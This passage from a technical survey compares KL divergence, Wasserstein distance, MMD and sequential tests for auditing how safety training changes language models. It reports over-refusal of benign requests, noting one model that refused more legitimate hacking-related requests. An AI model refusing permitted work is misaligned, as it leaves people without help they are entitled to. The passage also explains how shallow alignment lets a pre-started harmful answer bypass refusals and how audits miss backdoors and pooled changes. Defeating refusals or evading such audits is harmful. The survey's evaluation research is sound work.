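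KL also predicts fairly well how much a model forgets old tasks when it is trained on new ones. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested this in a small image-classification network, where a quadratic curve in the KL of the original model from the trained one explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. KL in the opposite direction, which training usually penalizes, explained 93%, total variation 80%, and changes in internal activations 52% to 55%. In language models trained on math, science questions and tool use, KL explained 71%. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and datasets, and some cases where a larger KL did not mean more forgetting. None of these experiments involved safety training, and *RL's Razor* did not compare KL with a transport distance, so its results don't show that KL would predict forgetting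 better than one.

### Where base and aligned models differ

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known use of per-token KL in safety research. It compares Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the chat versions aligned by Meta and Google. The researchers used a separate model to produce harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. For each instruction, they fed the same answer to the base and aligned versions and computed the KL between their next-token distributions at every position. In both families, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later on.

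Qi and colleagues infer that most of the KL divergence produced by alignment is in the opening words of a response. Consistent with this, about 96% of the aligned Llama model's responses began with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and about 97% of the aligned Gemma model's began with "I am unable". Base models could also continue a refusal that had been started for them. The base Llama model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the prompts, but this fell to between 2.1% and 16.4% when its response had to begin with one of five refusal phrases. Training could therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than its first words.

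The word "budget" is a little loose, because the chain rule averages over text that the trained model writes, whereas these curves follow harmful answers that an aligned model would almost never write. The curve usefully shows how the models would differ if a harmful answer were already under way, but its sum isn't the KL between their response distributions. The chat versions had also learned to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so not all of the divergence comes from safety training.

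A second experiment shows that the shape depends on the training data. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned Llama model further on 256 examples in which a harmful beginning is followed by a refusal, mixed with ordinary instructions. The KL from the base model rose sharply at later positions, and the model became harder to misuse in all three kinds of test they ran.

Where a change occurs in a response can matter more than its total size. In *LookAhead Tuning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary fine-tuning that weakens safety. They trained the aligned Llama-2 model on math problems and dialogue summaries, using methods that protect the first words of its responses. These methods led to a lower KL from the original model than other methods did over the first four tokens, but a similar KL over tokens five to eight. On average, their better method kept 98.0% of responses to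 harmful prompts safe, compared with 82.9% for standard fine-tuning.

### What later work found

Two later comparisons found the same early peak. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* compared a small reasoning model with a copy of itself that had safety instructions in its prompt, and found that KL spiked in the first 10 tokens and decayed after about 30. This measures the effect of instructions, not of training. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) compared a base Llama 3.1 model with an aligned Llama 3 model and found a similar decline, though part of the difference between the models may come from the version.

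Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, offers a mathematical explanation. Young gives every complete response a harm score from 0 to 1 and tracks the expected score as each token appears. The "harm information" of a position is the average squared change in the expected score at that position. If the expected harm is 0.5 at the start and the first token settles it at either 0 or 1, that token has harm information of 0.25 and all later tokens have none. Young proves that positions after the outcome is settled contribute nothing to the gradient that reduces harm. A second result is that when training pressure is weak, the KL at each position is at most proportional to its harm information. This result in effect assumes that every position can change independently, but a real network shares its weights across positions, so later tokens can still shift as a side effect.

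If this explanation is right, the peak should move when the decision comes later, and in newer designs it does. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has a model write an assessment of a conversation before it produces a token that states its decision. Between the aligned and unaligned versions of that model, KL was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision token and then faded. Both versions also differed sharply from the base model from the first token onward, because the base model starts answering immediately. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise trains reasoning models to assess a request and justify their verdict before refusing. So the 2024 result probably describes models that answer at once, not safety training in general.

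### Three objections

Language models rarely give a token zero probability, but KL can still be infinite in practice because many systems cut off unlikely tokens before sampling and stored probabilities often cover only part of the vocabulary. For this reason, *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which never exceeds log 2, to study reinforcement learning on math problems. Unlike KL, this divergence does not break down into a simple sum over tokens. Even a finite KL can depend heavily on rare events. If the trained model gives a response 1% of the time and the original gives it with probability e⁻²⁰⁰, that response alone adds nearly 2 nats.

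KL also counts a harmless paraphrase as change. Suppose a model used to say "I can't help with that" in 90% of its refusals and "I cannot help with that" in the other 10%, and training swaps the two shares. The KL is 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.76 nats. If the share of harmful responses instead rises from 1% to 10% and nothing else changes, the KL is only about 0.14 nats, roughly a twelfth of the KL for the change in wording.

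Supporters of KL can reply that penalized training should not cause such a swap, because the ideal model in the reward formula above keeps the relative probabilities of equally rewarded responses unchanged. In practice, training can also shift formatting. In the small reasoning model, bold-text markers and the word "Title" had some of the largest divergences, alongside openers such as "Sure". In the Llama comparison, the tokens that the base model still favored were mostly formatting and punctuation. A researcher can inspect the per-token terms and set such tokens aside, but must then decide which ones are harmless, which is the kind of judgment KL was supposed to avoid.

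The remaining practical objection is that an interface that returns only text doesn't provide the probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tried every model endpoint on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models. Of the 710 that responded, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Probabilities for each model's own output aren't enough, because an auditor also needs the original model's probabilities for text that the trained model wrote.

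Log probabilities are worth using where they are available. Chauvin and colleagues built a test on the average log probabilities of a single output token. It separated altered models from originals better than a test on sampled text, scoring 0.915 against 0.670, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the text test. The comparison shows how much information an auditor loses by seeing only text, although their statistic is not KL.

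### How KL limits W1

KL and W1 are not independent. If no two outcomes are more than a distance D apart, then

W1 ≤ D × total variation ≤ D × √(KL/2)

To prove the first inequality, consider a plan that leaves in place as much probability as the two distributions share at each outcome. The remaining probability equals the total variation, and the plan moves it a distance of at most D. The sum of probability times distance is therefore at most D × total variation, and the best plan's sum is no larger.

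The second inequality, known as Pinsker's inequality, takes three steps:

1. Let A be the set of outcomes that p makes more likely than q does, with total probability a under p and b under q. The total variation is a − b.
2. Merge all outcomes into "in A" and "not in A". Merging cannot increase KL, so KL is at least k = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)].
3. Hold a fixed and vary b. The slope of k − 2(a − b)² is (b − a) × [1/(b(1 − b)) − 4]. The bracket is never negative, because b(1 − b) is at most 1/4. The expression therefore falls until b = a, where it is zero, and rises afterwards. It follows that KL ≥ k ≥ 2(a − b)², which rearranges to the inequality.

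In the four-level example, D is 3, total variation is 0.5 and KL is about 0.70. The three quantities are 1.35, 1.5 and about 1.78, in the right order.

A small KL therefore guarantees a small W1, and the same bound holds for every ground cost with the same maximum distance. If an encoder produces vectors of length 1, no two texts are more than 2 apart, so a KL of 0.02 nats means W1 is at most 0.2 for any such encoder. This is a strong argument for KL, since the choice of ground cost is the main weakness of transport distances.

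However, W1 can never exceed D, so the bound adds no information once KL reaches 2 nats. A difference of 0.01 nats per token reaches that level after 200 tokens. For long responses, the bound is therefore informative only when training has barely changed the model.

A small W1 does not guarantee a small KL. If one model always gives one response and the other always gives a slightly different one, W1 is the small distance between the two responses, but KL is infinite. The swap between "can't" and "cannot" is a less extreme example, with a KL of 1.76 nats and a W1 that would be close to zero under most encoders.

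### When to use which

The choice depends first on access to the models. A developer with the weights of both models can compute KL by sampling responses from one and scoring them with the other. An outside auditor who receives only text has to use a transport distance, a statistical test on samples, or a divergence between distributions of scores.

Someone with full access still has to decide whether paraphrase should count as a change. It should if they want to know whether training changed anything it wasn't meant to, since an unexpected change in wording may be the first sign of a problem, but not if they want to describe how the content users receive has changed. A developer can also compute both measures on the same responses. A large KL with a small W1 means either that the model mostly changed its wording or that the encoder missed a difference in meaning, and a developer can quickly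 find out which by reading the responses at the positions with the highest KL.

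## Why others prefer statistical tests

An estimated distance alone doesn't show whether a model changed. Suppose a developer compares toxicity scores before and after an update and finds a W1 distance of 0.02. Two samples from one unchanged model would also be some distance apart, so the 0.02 could be noise. Supporters of statistical tests want to check whether it is first. Richter and colleagues criticize raw Wasserstein distances because an auditor with an estimate still lacks a "decision rule" for drawing conclusions about the true distance.

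The noise between runs can be large. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) twice asked two small open-weight models the same questions about matters such as self-interest (whether a model turns down resources or influence that its task doesn't require). Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the share of acceptable answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two runs, even though the model and settings were the same. A 3-point difference between one run before training and one run after would therefore be weak evidence that the model had changed.

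A test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the two models behave identically. The auditor picks a false alarm rate, often 5%, and rejects the null hypothesis only if data this extreme would occur no more often than that when the hypothesis is true. The test's power is the probability of detecting a real change. Ordinary tests keep their false alarm rate only if the auditor fixes the sample size in advance and tests once. An auditor who runs a 5% test on each of 20 fresh batches from an unchanged model has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. A regulator who checks a deployed model every week would soon have this problem.

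### Behavioral shift auditing

Richter and colleagues avoid the problem with a method in which the auditor bets against the null hypothesis. Their null hypothesis is that the behavior distributions of the two models are no further apart than a tolerance ε, which can be zero. If that is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, so large winnings are evidence of a change. The procedure is as follows:

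1. Start with a wealth of 1 and choose a false alarm rate α.
2. Run both models on a new batch of prompts and give each response a behavior score between 0 and 1.
3. Feed the scores to a small neural network φ, whose outputs always stay between −0.5 and 0.5. For each prompt, compute [1 + φ(original model's score) − φ(new model's score)] / e^ε. The product over the batch is the betting score.
4. Multiply the wealth by the betting score.
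5. If the wealth has reached 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% false alarm rate, stop and report a change.
6. Otherwise, retrain φ on all the scores so far to make future winnings as large as possible, and return to step 2.

The network never bets on data it has already seen, so it cannot profit from memorizing noise.

Suppose the original model is toxic on 10% of prompts and the new one on 40%, independently, and that φ is 0.2 for harmless responses and −0.2 for toxic ones. If ε is zero, the wealth is multiplied by 1.4 on the 36% of prompts where only the new model is toxic, and by 0.6 on the 6% where only the original is. It grows by about 9% per prompt and reaches 20 after roughly 33 prompts. If the new model is also toxic on 10% of prompts, gains and losses are equally common. The wealth then tends to shrink, because a 40% gain followed by a 40% loss leaves 84% of it.

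The false alarm guarantee depends on the neural net distance, which is the largest difference in average output that any permitted network can produce between the two sets of scores. This definition is much like the dual form of W1. If the distance is at most ε, the average multiplier for a prompt is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1, so the expected wealth never rises above its starting value. Ville's inequality then implies that the wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the auditor looks.

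Richter and colleagues also state that the test will eventually detect any distance above ε, but this is only guaranteed when ε is zero. In the example, if the largest output allowed is 0.2, the neural net distance is 0.12. With ε at 0.10, the distance is above the tolerance, but the wealth shrinks by about 1% per prompt even with the best permitted network. The test can therefore miss a change that is only slightly above the tolerance, although its false alarm guarantee still holds.

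### The toxicity experiments

The main experiments used the three model families and the ten checkpoints of each with weakened safety, so the evidence concerns the loss of safety training rather than its addition. Each model continued passages from a public set of prompts, and Perspective API, a tool for moderating online comments, scored the continuations for toxicity. With α at 5% and up to 2,000 samples, the test detected even the Llama checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80% of 48 repetitions.

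Richter and colleagues used W1 to order the checkpoints by size of change. The test needed fewer samples for checkpoints with a larger W1 from the original. They reject W1 as a way to decide whether a change occurred, but they found it useful for describing how large the change was.

They measured false alarms by comparing each original model with itself under different random seeds. The betting test's false alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three families, even with 4,000 samples. They also repeated an ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves, after each new batch. That test raised false alarms in 8.3% of runs for two of the three families, compared with at most 4.2% for the betting test. With only 24 runs per model, that is two false alarms compared with one or none, so the mathematical argument supports the betting test much more strongly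 than this experiment does.

A further experiment allowed for some change. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of unrelated tasks, such as translation and mathematics, and asked whether it had become more toxic. They took two values of ε from measured comparisons:

- 0.0038, the neural net distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling parameters, including a higher temperature (a setting that makes responses more random).
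- 0.076, the distance between Llama 3 and a version that another developer had tuned to refuse less.

Under the stricter tolerance, a change is acceptable if it is no larger than one a user could cause by adjusting the settings. At that level, the test detected all five fine-tuned models in every run. Detection fell as the tolerance rose, as expected. The model furthest from the original was one trained on tasks that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, rather than the one that refused less. An auditor might not have thought to check it, since nothing in its training was meant to affect safety.

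### MMD and the permutation test

Behavioral shift auditing needs a score for the behavior in question. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare the responses themselves. It requires a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of any two responses:

MMD = average similarity within sample A + average similarity within sample B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If both samples come from the same model, responses are as similar across samples as within them, and the expected result is zero. This formula gives the squared distance, and only its square root satisfies the triangle inequality.

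The kernel matters as much to MMD as the ground cost does to W1. In the four-rating example, if the kernel assigns a similarity of 1 to identical ratings and 0 to all others, MMD is 0.395 both for the model that became mostly safe and for the one whose responses gathered at rating 3. Like total variation, this kernel ignores the order of the ratings. If similarity instead falls evenly from 1 for identical ratings to 0 for opposite ends of the scale, MMD is 0.415 for the mostly safe model and 0.097 for the other.

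A permutation test checks whether an MMD value is larger than chance would produce. The auditor pools the responses from both models, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of the original sizes and recomputes MMD. The auditor repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles in which MMD is at least as large as it was for the real samples. This works because, if both models have the same distribution, it makes no difference which model a response came from. The procedure works with any statistic, including W1, so an auditor who prefers transport distances can still control false alarms.

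Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used MMD in *Model Equality Testing* to check whether companies selling access to Meta's Llama models were serving the models that Meta had released. A company might have compressed the weights to save money (quantization) or added a hidden watermark to the text. Their kernel counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. In simulations with 25 prompts, ten responses per prompt and at most 50 tokens per response, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking. For this result, they drew extra samples from the original model to find the range of MMD values that could arise by chance. Permutation, which needs no extra samples, gave the same trends but may have less power.

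They then tested 31 commercial services in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from Meta's weights. Because MMD also measures distance, they could estimate the size of each deviation. For one provider's version of Llama 3 8B, it was 0.03, about the same as the distance between the genuine model and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's product. This estimate took about 100 responses per prompt, ten times as many as the test required.

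In the experiment closest to safety training, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of either Wikipedia text or code, at a low learning rate. After one pass over the data, the test detected the change more than half the time. The test prompts were all from Wikipedia, so training on code had changed how the model wrote about other subjects. Safety training is usually far more extensive, so it would probably be easy to detect with almost any set of prompts.

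This kernel depends only on how often each token appears at each position, so it can miss differences in how tokens are combined. Suppose one model answers "Yes, safe" half the time and "No, unsafe" otherwise, while another answers "Yes, unsafe" and "No, safe" equally often. Each word appears at each position as often in one model's answers as in the other's, so MMD is zero, even though the models never give the same answer. Kernels that compare whole responses would detect the difference, but they need many more samples, since long responses rarely repeat exactly.

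### Tests based on ranks and tool choices

A test using the same kernel can also reject a model over a trivial difference. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that such a test rejected one provider's copy of a Mistral model in 100% of trials. The provider's software left out the space at the start of each response, which shifted every later character by one place. When the researchers put the space back, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

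Their alternative compares one response per prompt from the provider with 100 from a trusted copy of the model. At each position, the trusted model ranks all tokens from most to least likely, and a response's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. A high score means that the response contains many tokens that the trusted model ranks as unlikely. If the provider's response scores higher than 63 of the 100 trusted responses, its percentile is 0.63. When the two models are the same, the percentiles over many prompts spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the researchers use the Cramér–von Mises test to check whether they do.

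With 100 queries to the provider, this test was more powerful than MMD in most comparisons. Zhu and colleagues averaged each test's power over cases where a substitute model produced anywhere from none to all of the provider's responses. For a version of Gemma 2 compressed to 4 bits, the rank test averaged 0.39 and MMD averaged 0.21. The rank test was also more powerful for every fine-tuned model they tried, whether the training data was benign or harmful. However, an auditor needs a trusted copy of the model that can supply token probabilities, and a score based on likelihood doesn't measure whether the unlikely words are dangerous.

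Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, compare models by the tools they choose rather than the text they write. Many models now work as agents that call software tools, and some services return only the tool call. Each of 20 test scenarios pairs a neutral request with several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar event. The auditor records 50 choices per scenario from each model. Two choices have a similarity of 1 if they match and come from the same scenario, and 0 otherwise, so MMD becomes a sum of squared differences between the two models' shares for each tool. A permutation test that swaps model labels only within a scenario gives the p-value.

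The test told apart all 630 pairs formed from 36 open-weight models and never rejected a model compared with itself. The text-based tests did about as well on this task. They did much worse when Wang and colleagues kept the weights fixed and added a system prompt, an instruction that a provider places before the user's message. The table shows how many of five unchanged models each test rejected:

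| Test | A single space | "You are a helpful assistant." | Customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD on text | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 of 15 |
| Rank test | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 of 15 |
| MMD on tool choices | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 of 15 |

Wang and colleagues count every rejection as a false positive because the weights had not changed. That is right if the test is meant to identify which model a company is serving. But a customer-service prompt changes what users read, so a regulator who certified the whole service might want to know about it. A test that is insensitive to such prompts could also miss the effects of safety training. Choosing between equivalent calendar tools has little to do with refusing harmful requests, so safety training could change refusals a great deal while barely affecting these choices.

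### Placing whole models in one space

A test on two models gives one result, but researchers often have dozens of models or checkpoints to compare. The data kernel perspective space represents each model as a point. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, build it by giving every model the same prompts and using an encoder to turn the responses into vectors. They average each model's response vectors for each prompt and represent the model by the list of averages. They then compute the distance between every pair of lists and use multidimensional scaling to find points in a low-dimensional space whose distances match the computed ones as closely as possible.

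In one demonstration, researchers made 550 versions of a Llama 2 model by adding to its prompt a sentence about the statistician Ronald Fisher, either on his contributions to statistics or on his role in the eugenics movement. Mapping the versions by their responses to 100 questions about Fisher separated the two groups. A version's position on the map also helped predict how often it would answer "yes" to "Was RA Fisher great?", which was not one of the 100 questions. Helm and colleagues use the same approach to predict a model's safety from the safety of nearby models. A developer could place a model on such a map before and after safety training to see whether training moved it toward models known to be safe.

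For a single prompt, the squared distance between two average response vectors is an MMD whose kernel is the dot product. W1 with Euclidean distance as the ground cost is never smaller than the unsquared distance between the averages, but it can be much larger. Suppose one model refuses half the time and complies fully otherwise, while another always gives a partial answer whose vector lies halfway between. Their averages coincide, so the distance between the averages is zero, but W1 is half the distance between a refusal and full compliance. The distance between averages can therefore miss the change when safety training replaces a mix of refusals and full answers with partial ones, which is a serious limitation.

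Researchers also have to estimate the averages from sampled responses. Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues (2024), in *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space*, proved that the estimated positions approach the true ones as the number of responses per prompt grows, provided that the responses don't become too variable as more prompts are added. Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues (2026), in *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models*, bounded the error for a limited number of responses. The main term of their bound shrinks with the square root of that number, so halving that term takes four times as many responses. Helm and colleagues used just one response per prompt in their experiments, so part of the distance between any two of their models is noise.

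### What a test can miss

Critics of testing point out that almost any training changes a model at least slightly, so with enough samples a test for exact equality will nearly always reject. Kaplan defines the minimum detectable drift as the change that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors for a two-sided 5% test. By this formula, about 39,000 independent responses from each model are enough to detect a change in the refusal rate from 50% to 51%, and 3.9 million are enough to detect a change of a tenth of a percentage point. A small p-value can therefore come from a large change or from a large number of responses, and few people would call a model less safe over a tenth of a point in its refusal rate.

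Tests can also miss changes that matter. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not designed to find highly isolated behaviors, such as a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase. If a dangerous response appears on one prompt in 10,000, an auditor who draws 4,000 prompts at random has a 67% chance of never seeing it, in which case a transport distance computed from the same responses would miss it too.

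Pooling different behaviors hides changes that are much more common. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behavior, Kaplan found clear shifts in two of them, while the overall score did not move. Test settings can also hide changes. One model in the study was trained on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful. When it reasoned before answering, its share of acceptable answers about self-interest was only 1.2 percentage points lower than after training on correct advice alone, a difference within the noise. With reasoning turned off, the difference was 30.4 points for the same weights, which an auditor who tested only the default setting would have missed.

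A test on a behavior distribution is also only as good as its score. Richter and colleagues added random noise to the toxicity scores and found that the test needed more samples but eventually reached the same detection rates. A consistent bias, such as scoring everything too low, does not hurt the test if the network can learn to correct for it. A score that measures the wrong thing is a harder problem. An auditor who uses politeness as a stand-in for safety might detect a change that has nothing to do with safety, or miss a model that gives dangerous instructions politely. Prompts and responses alone may not be enough to build a valid score for deception or for deliberately poor performance on tests.

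### Testing against a tolerance

Supporters of testing can answer the complaint that tests flag trivial changes by replacing the null hypothesis of no change with one of no change larger than some tolerance. Richter and colleagues do this, using ε as the tolerance. Kaplan instead addresses comparisons that detect no change, and reports an equivalence bound for each, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval for the change. Readers can then see how large a change the test could have missed and decide whether they can accept it.

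In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) check individual tokens against a trusted copy that uses the same random seed. They set their alarm threshold from a pool of configurations they consider acceptable, such as the same model on different types of chip. This tolerance made the method less sensitive. For one Qwen model, harmless differences between two chips made it harder to detect a temperature increase from 1.0 to 1.1.

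A tolerance answers the objection, but using one requires a distance to measure the size of the change. Even Kaplan's percentage points are a distance, because with only two outcomes the difference in shares is the total variation. The choice of tolerance can also determine the test's result. In a second application, Richter and colleagues tested translation quality and set the tolerance, ε, to the change produced by adding worked examples to Llama 3's prompt. For the 8-billion-parameter model, ε was about 0.007, and the test nearly always detected a switch to Aya, a multilingual model, within 100 samples. For the 70-billion-parameter model, ε was 0.06, and the test found no difference from a larger Aya model after 600 samples, although Aya's average translation score was 55% higher.

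The neural net distance is an awkward unit for setting a tolerance ε. Its estimates for two of the Llama checkpoints kept rising until the researchers had used every prompt, so they fell back on a rule of thumb based on the batch size and the maximum number of samples. Another auditor with a different network or budget would get a different ε from the same two models. A tolerance stated in W1 is easier to interpret, because it directly limits how far the average toxicity score can have moved and doesn't depend on a network.

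## Which prompts and which comparison point to use

A W1 of 0.1 means little unless the evaluator states which prompts the two models answered and which distribution was the comparison point. For the same two models, changing how prompts are chosen or combined can move the distance from zero to its maximum.

### Four comparison points

| Comparison point | Question it answers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
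| The checkpoint just before safety training | What did safety training change? | Few developers release it |
| The base model | What did all training after pretraining change? | It needs a different prompt format |
| A human population | How closely do the model's answers match people's? | Someone has to choose the people |
| A target policy | How far is the model from the intended behavior? | Someone has to specify the target |

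The checkpoint just before safety training gives the cleanest comparison, because the two models differ only in that training. OLMo-3, an open model family, is unusual in having a public checkpoint for each training stage. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) used these checkpoints to test how well interventions on a model's internal representations could steer it. In the branch trained for chat, the steering score fell from 1.8 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.6 after preference training and 0.3 at the end. In the branch trained for reasoning, it fell from 4.2 to 1.2 and then rose to 6.4, so comparing only the first and last checkpoints would miss the drop. Even OLMo-3 doesn't isolate safety training, because its chat branch mixes safety data with ordinary chat and instruction data.

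Base models are easier to obtain, but a distance measured from one includes the effects of instruction tuning. They also need a different prompt format, because they have not learned to use the special markers in a chat model's template. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) therefore gave the OLMo-3 base model plain-text labels for the user and the assistant, and gave the trained versions their own templates. This is reasonable, but some of any measured distance could come from the difference in format. An evaluator can check by running the trained model in both formats and measuring the distance between the two sets of responses.

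Comparing the model with a human population, as in OpinionQA, measures how close it is to people, and this can stay the same even when the model has changed a lot. Of the four comparison points, only a target policy shows whether the model moved in the intended direction. In the self-distillation experiment on Qwen3-0.6B, the target was the original model with safety instructions in its prompt. If the distance to the target falls during training, the model has moved closer to what the developer wanted, although the target may be a poor one.

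### Pooled and per-prompt distances

Suppose an evaluator has chosen the prompts and given each one a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. There are two ways to get a single number. The pooled distance mixes all of a model's responses into one distribution and compares the two mixtures. The per-prompt distance compares the two models' responses to each prompt separately and then averages:

pooled distance = W1(weighted mixture of the original model's responses, weighted mixture of the trained model's responses)

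per-prompt distance = weighted average over prompts of W1(original model's responses to the prompt, trained model's responses to the prompt)

The pooled W1 is never larger than the per-prompt average:

1. For each prompt, take the cheapest transport plan between the two models' responses.
2. Multiply each plan by its prompt's weight and add the plans together. The row and column totals are now those of the two mixtures, so the sum is a valid plan for the pooled comparison.
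3. The cost of this plan is the per-prompt average. The cheapest pooled plan costs the same or less.

Pooling responses across prompts can give a smaller distance than comparing them prompt by prompt, because the pooled plan may pair the original model's response to one prompt with the trained model's response to a different prompt.

In the extreme case, training reverses the model's behavior on every prompt. Half the prompts are harmful and half benign, and the evaluator labels each response 0 if the model complies and 1 if it refuses. The original model complies with every harmful request and refuses every benign one, and the trained model does the opposite.

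| | Refuses harmful prompts | Refuses benign prompts | Refuses overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Trained model | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| W1 between the models | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The pooled distance is zero even though training has turned the worst possible model into the best possible one and the per-prompt distance is 1, the largest possible value. Pooled total variation and pooled KL are also zero, so changing the distance doesn't help. The betting test by Richter and colleagues would also miss the reversal because, although it runs both models on the same prompts, its expected winnings depend only on each model's overall distribution of scores.

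A compromise is to treat the prompt as part of the outcome and count the distance moved between prompts as well as between responses. Chemseddine, Hagemann and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Wasserstein Distances with Applications in Bayesian OT Flow Matching*, studied this for image generation and for reconstructing data from noisy measurements. They gave a counterexample to an earlier paper's claim that the W1 distance between such joint distributions equals the average of the per-condition distances. The joint distance can be smaller because the move to a neighboring condition may be shorter than the move within one. Their conditional Wasserstein distance forbids moves between conditions and so equals the per-condition average. (For W2, the average is over squared distances, with the square root taken at the end.) For KL, the chain rule makes the joint divergence over prompts and responses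 exactly equal to the per-prompt average.

MMD can also be restricted to comparing responses to the same prompt. The kernel that Gao and colleagues used gives two responses a similarity of zero unless they answer the same prompt. When all prompts are equally likely, as in their experiments, MMD is proportional to the average of the per-prompt values. When they are not, each prompt's value is weighted by the square of its probability, because both responses in a pair must come from that prompt. An evaluator who wants to weight prompts by their probabilities instead can compute MMD for each prompt and then take the weighted average.

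Pooling answers across questions is sometimes the right choice. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, propose a training method for questions on which people reasonably disagree. The developer decides how often each side should appear, and the method penalizes the model when its answers, pooled over many questions, diverge from that target. They argue that users need the sides to appear in the right proportions overall, not within repeated answers to the same question. For safety, however, the main question is which requests a model refuses, and pooling discards that information.

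The per-prompt distance requires several sampled responses to each prompt. Many safety evaluations instead use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, so each prompt gets one fixed response. Greedy decoding can exaggerate small changes. If a model's probability of opening with a refusal rises from 49% to 51%, its greedy response may switch from complying to refusing, which would make the measured distance 1 instead of about 0.02.

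### Opposite failures in real models

Reversals as complete as the invented one are unlikely, but real models do fail in opposite ways. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models on four sets of prompts. They measured over-refusal, the share of benign prompts a model refuses, and harmful compliance, the share of toxic prompts that get an unsafe response. Across the models, the correlation between the two was −0.03. These are some of the results on OR-Bench, a set built around harmless requests that look dangerous:

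| Model | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.30% | 11.12% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.70% | 40.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.71% | 0.26% |

Suppose an evaluator counts both kinds of error as failures and uses a set in which 73% of the prompts are benign. By these figures, Llama and DeepSeek both fail on about 8.2% of prompts, so the pooled distance between them is practically zero. The average per-prompt distance is at least 0.16, because their failure rates differ by 11 percentage points on benign prompts and 29 on toxic ones. This example compares two companies' models rather than one model before and after safety training, but safety training could easily reduce one kind of error while increasing the other.

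Anthropic reported such a trade-off in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (a system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks, published at release). In tests of hacking-related requests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

### Dilution, strata and weights

The per-prompt average dilutes large shifts that affect only a few prompts. If responses to 1% of the prompts shift by 3 steps on the four-level harm scale and the rest do not move, the average is 0.03 steps, the same as if every prompt shifted by 0.03 steps. The first case might be a model that now gives full instructions for one type of weapon, and the second might be a slight change in tone. The root mean square of the per-prompt distances distinguishes these cases, since it is 0.30 in the first and 0.03 in the second. A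 simpler option is to report the share of prompts that moved by more than one step. Neither measure helps if the set contains none of the affected prompts, and statistical tests miss isolated behaviors for the same reason.

Most developers deal with dilution by dividing the prompts into groups, or strata, and reporting each group separately. The obvious strata are harmful, borderline and benign prompts. The weighted average of the distances within strata always lies between the fully pooled distance and the per-prompt average, so stratifying recovers some of what pooling loses. It recovers everything in the reversal example, but in other cases changes can still cancel within a stratum.

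Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests on clearly harmful, clearly benign and ambiguous requests. The harmful and benign requests cover 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of the harmful requests, compared with 96.34% for Claude Opus 5. Its over-refusal rate on benign requests was 0%, compared with 0.09% for Opus 5. More than half of the 1.67-point gap on harmful requests came from one area, illegal substances. If all 16 areas had the same number of prompts, the gap in that area would be more than 13 points, so even averaging over only the harmful prompts greatly dilutes the change.

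The prompts also need to leave room for improvement. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined results from HELM Safety, a public collection of safety tests, and counted a response as a pass only if two AI judges both gave it a perfect score. Pass rates on the easier sets of harmful requests were between 0.92 and 0.94, so an average model could improve by at most 0.08. On HarmBench, a harder set, the pass rate was 0.67. These models were all finished products, and a checkpoint from before safety training would probably fail much more often. This limit therefore matters most when a developer compares two versions that have both had safety training. An easy set can still reveal that a model has become less safe.

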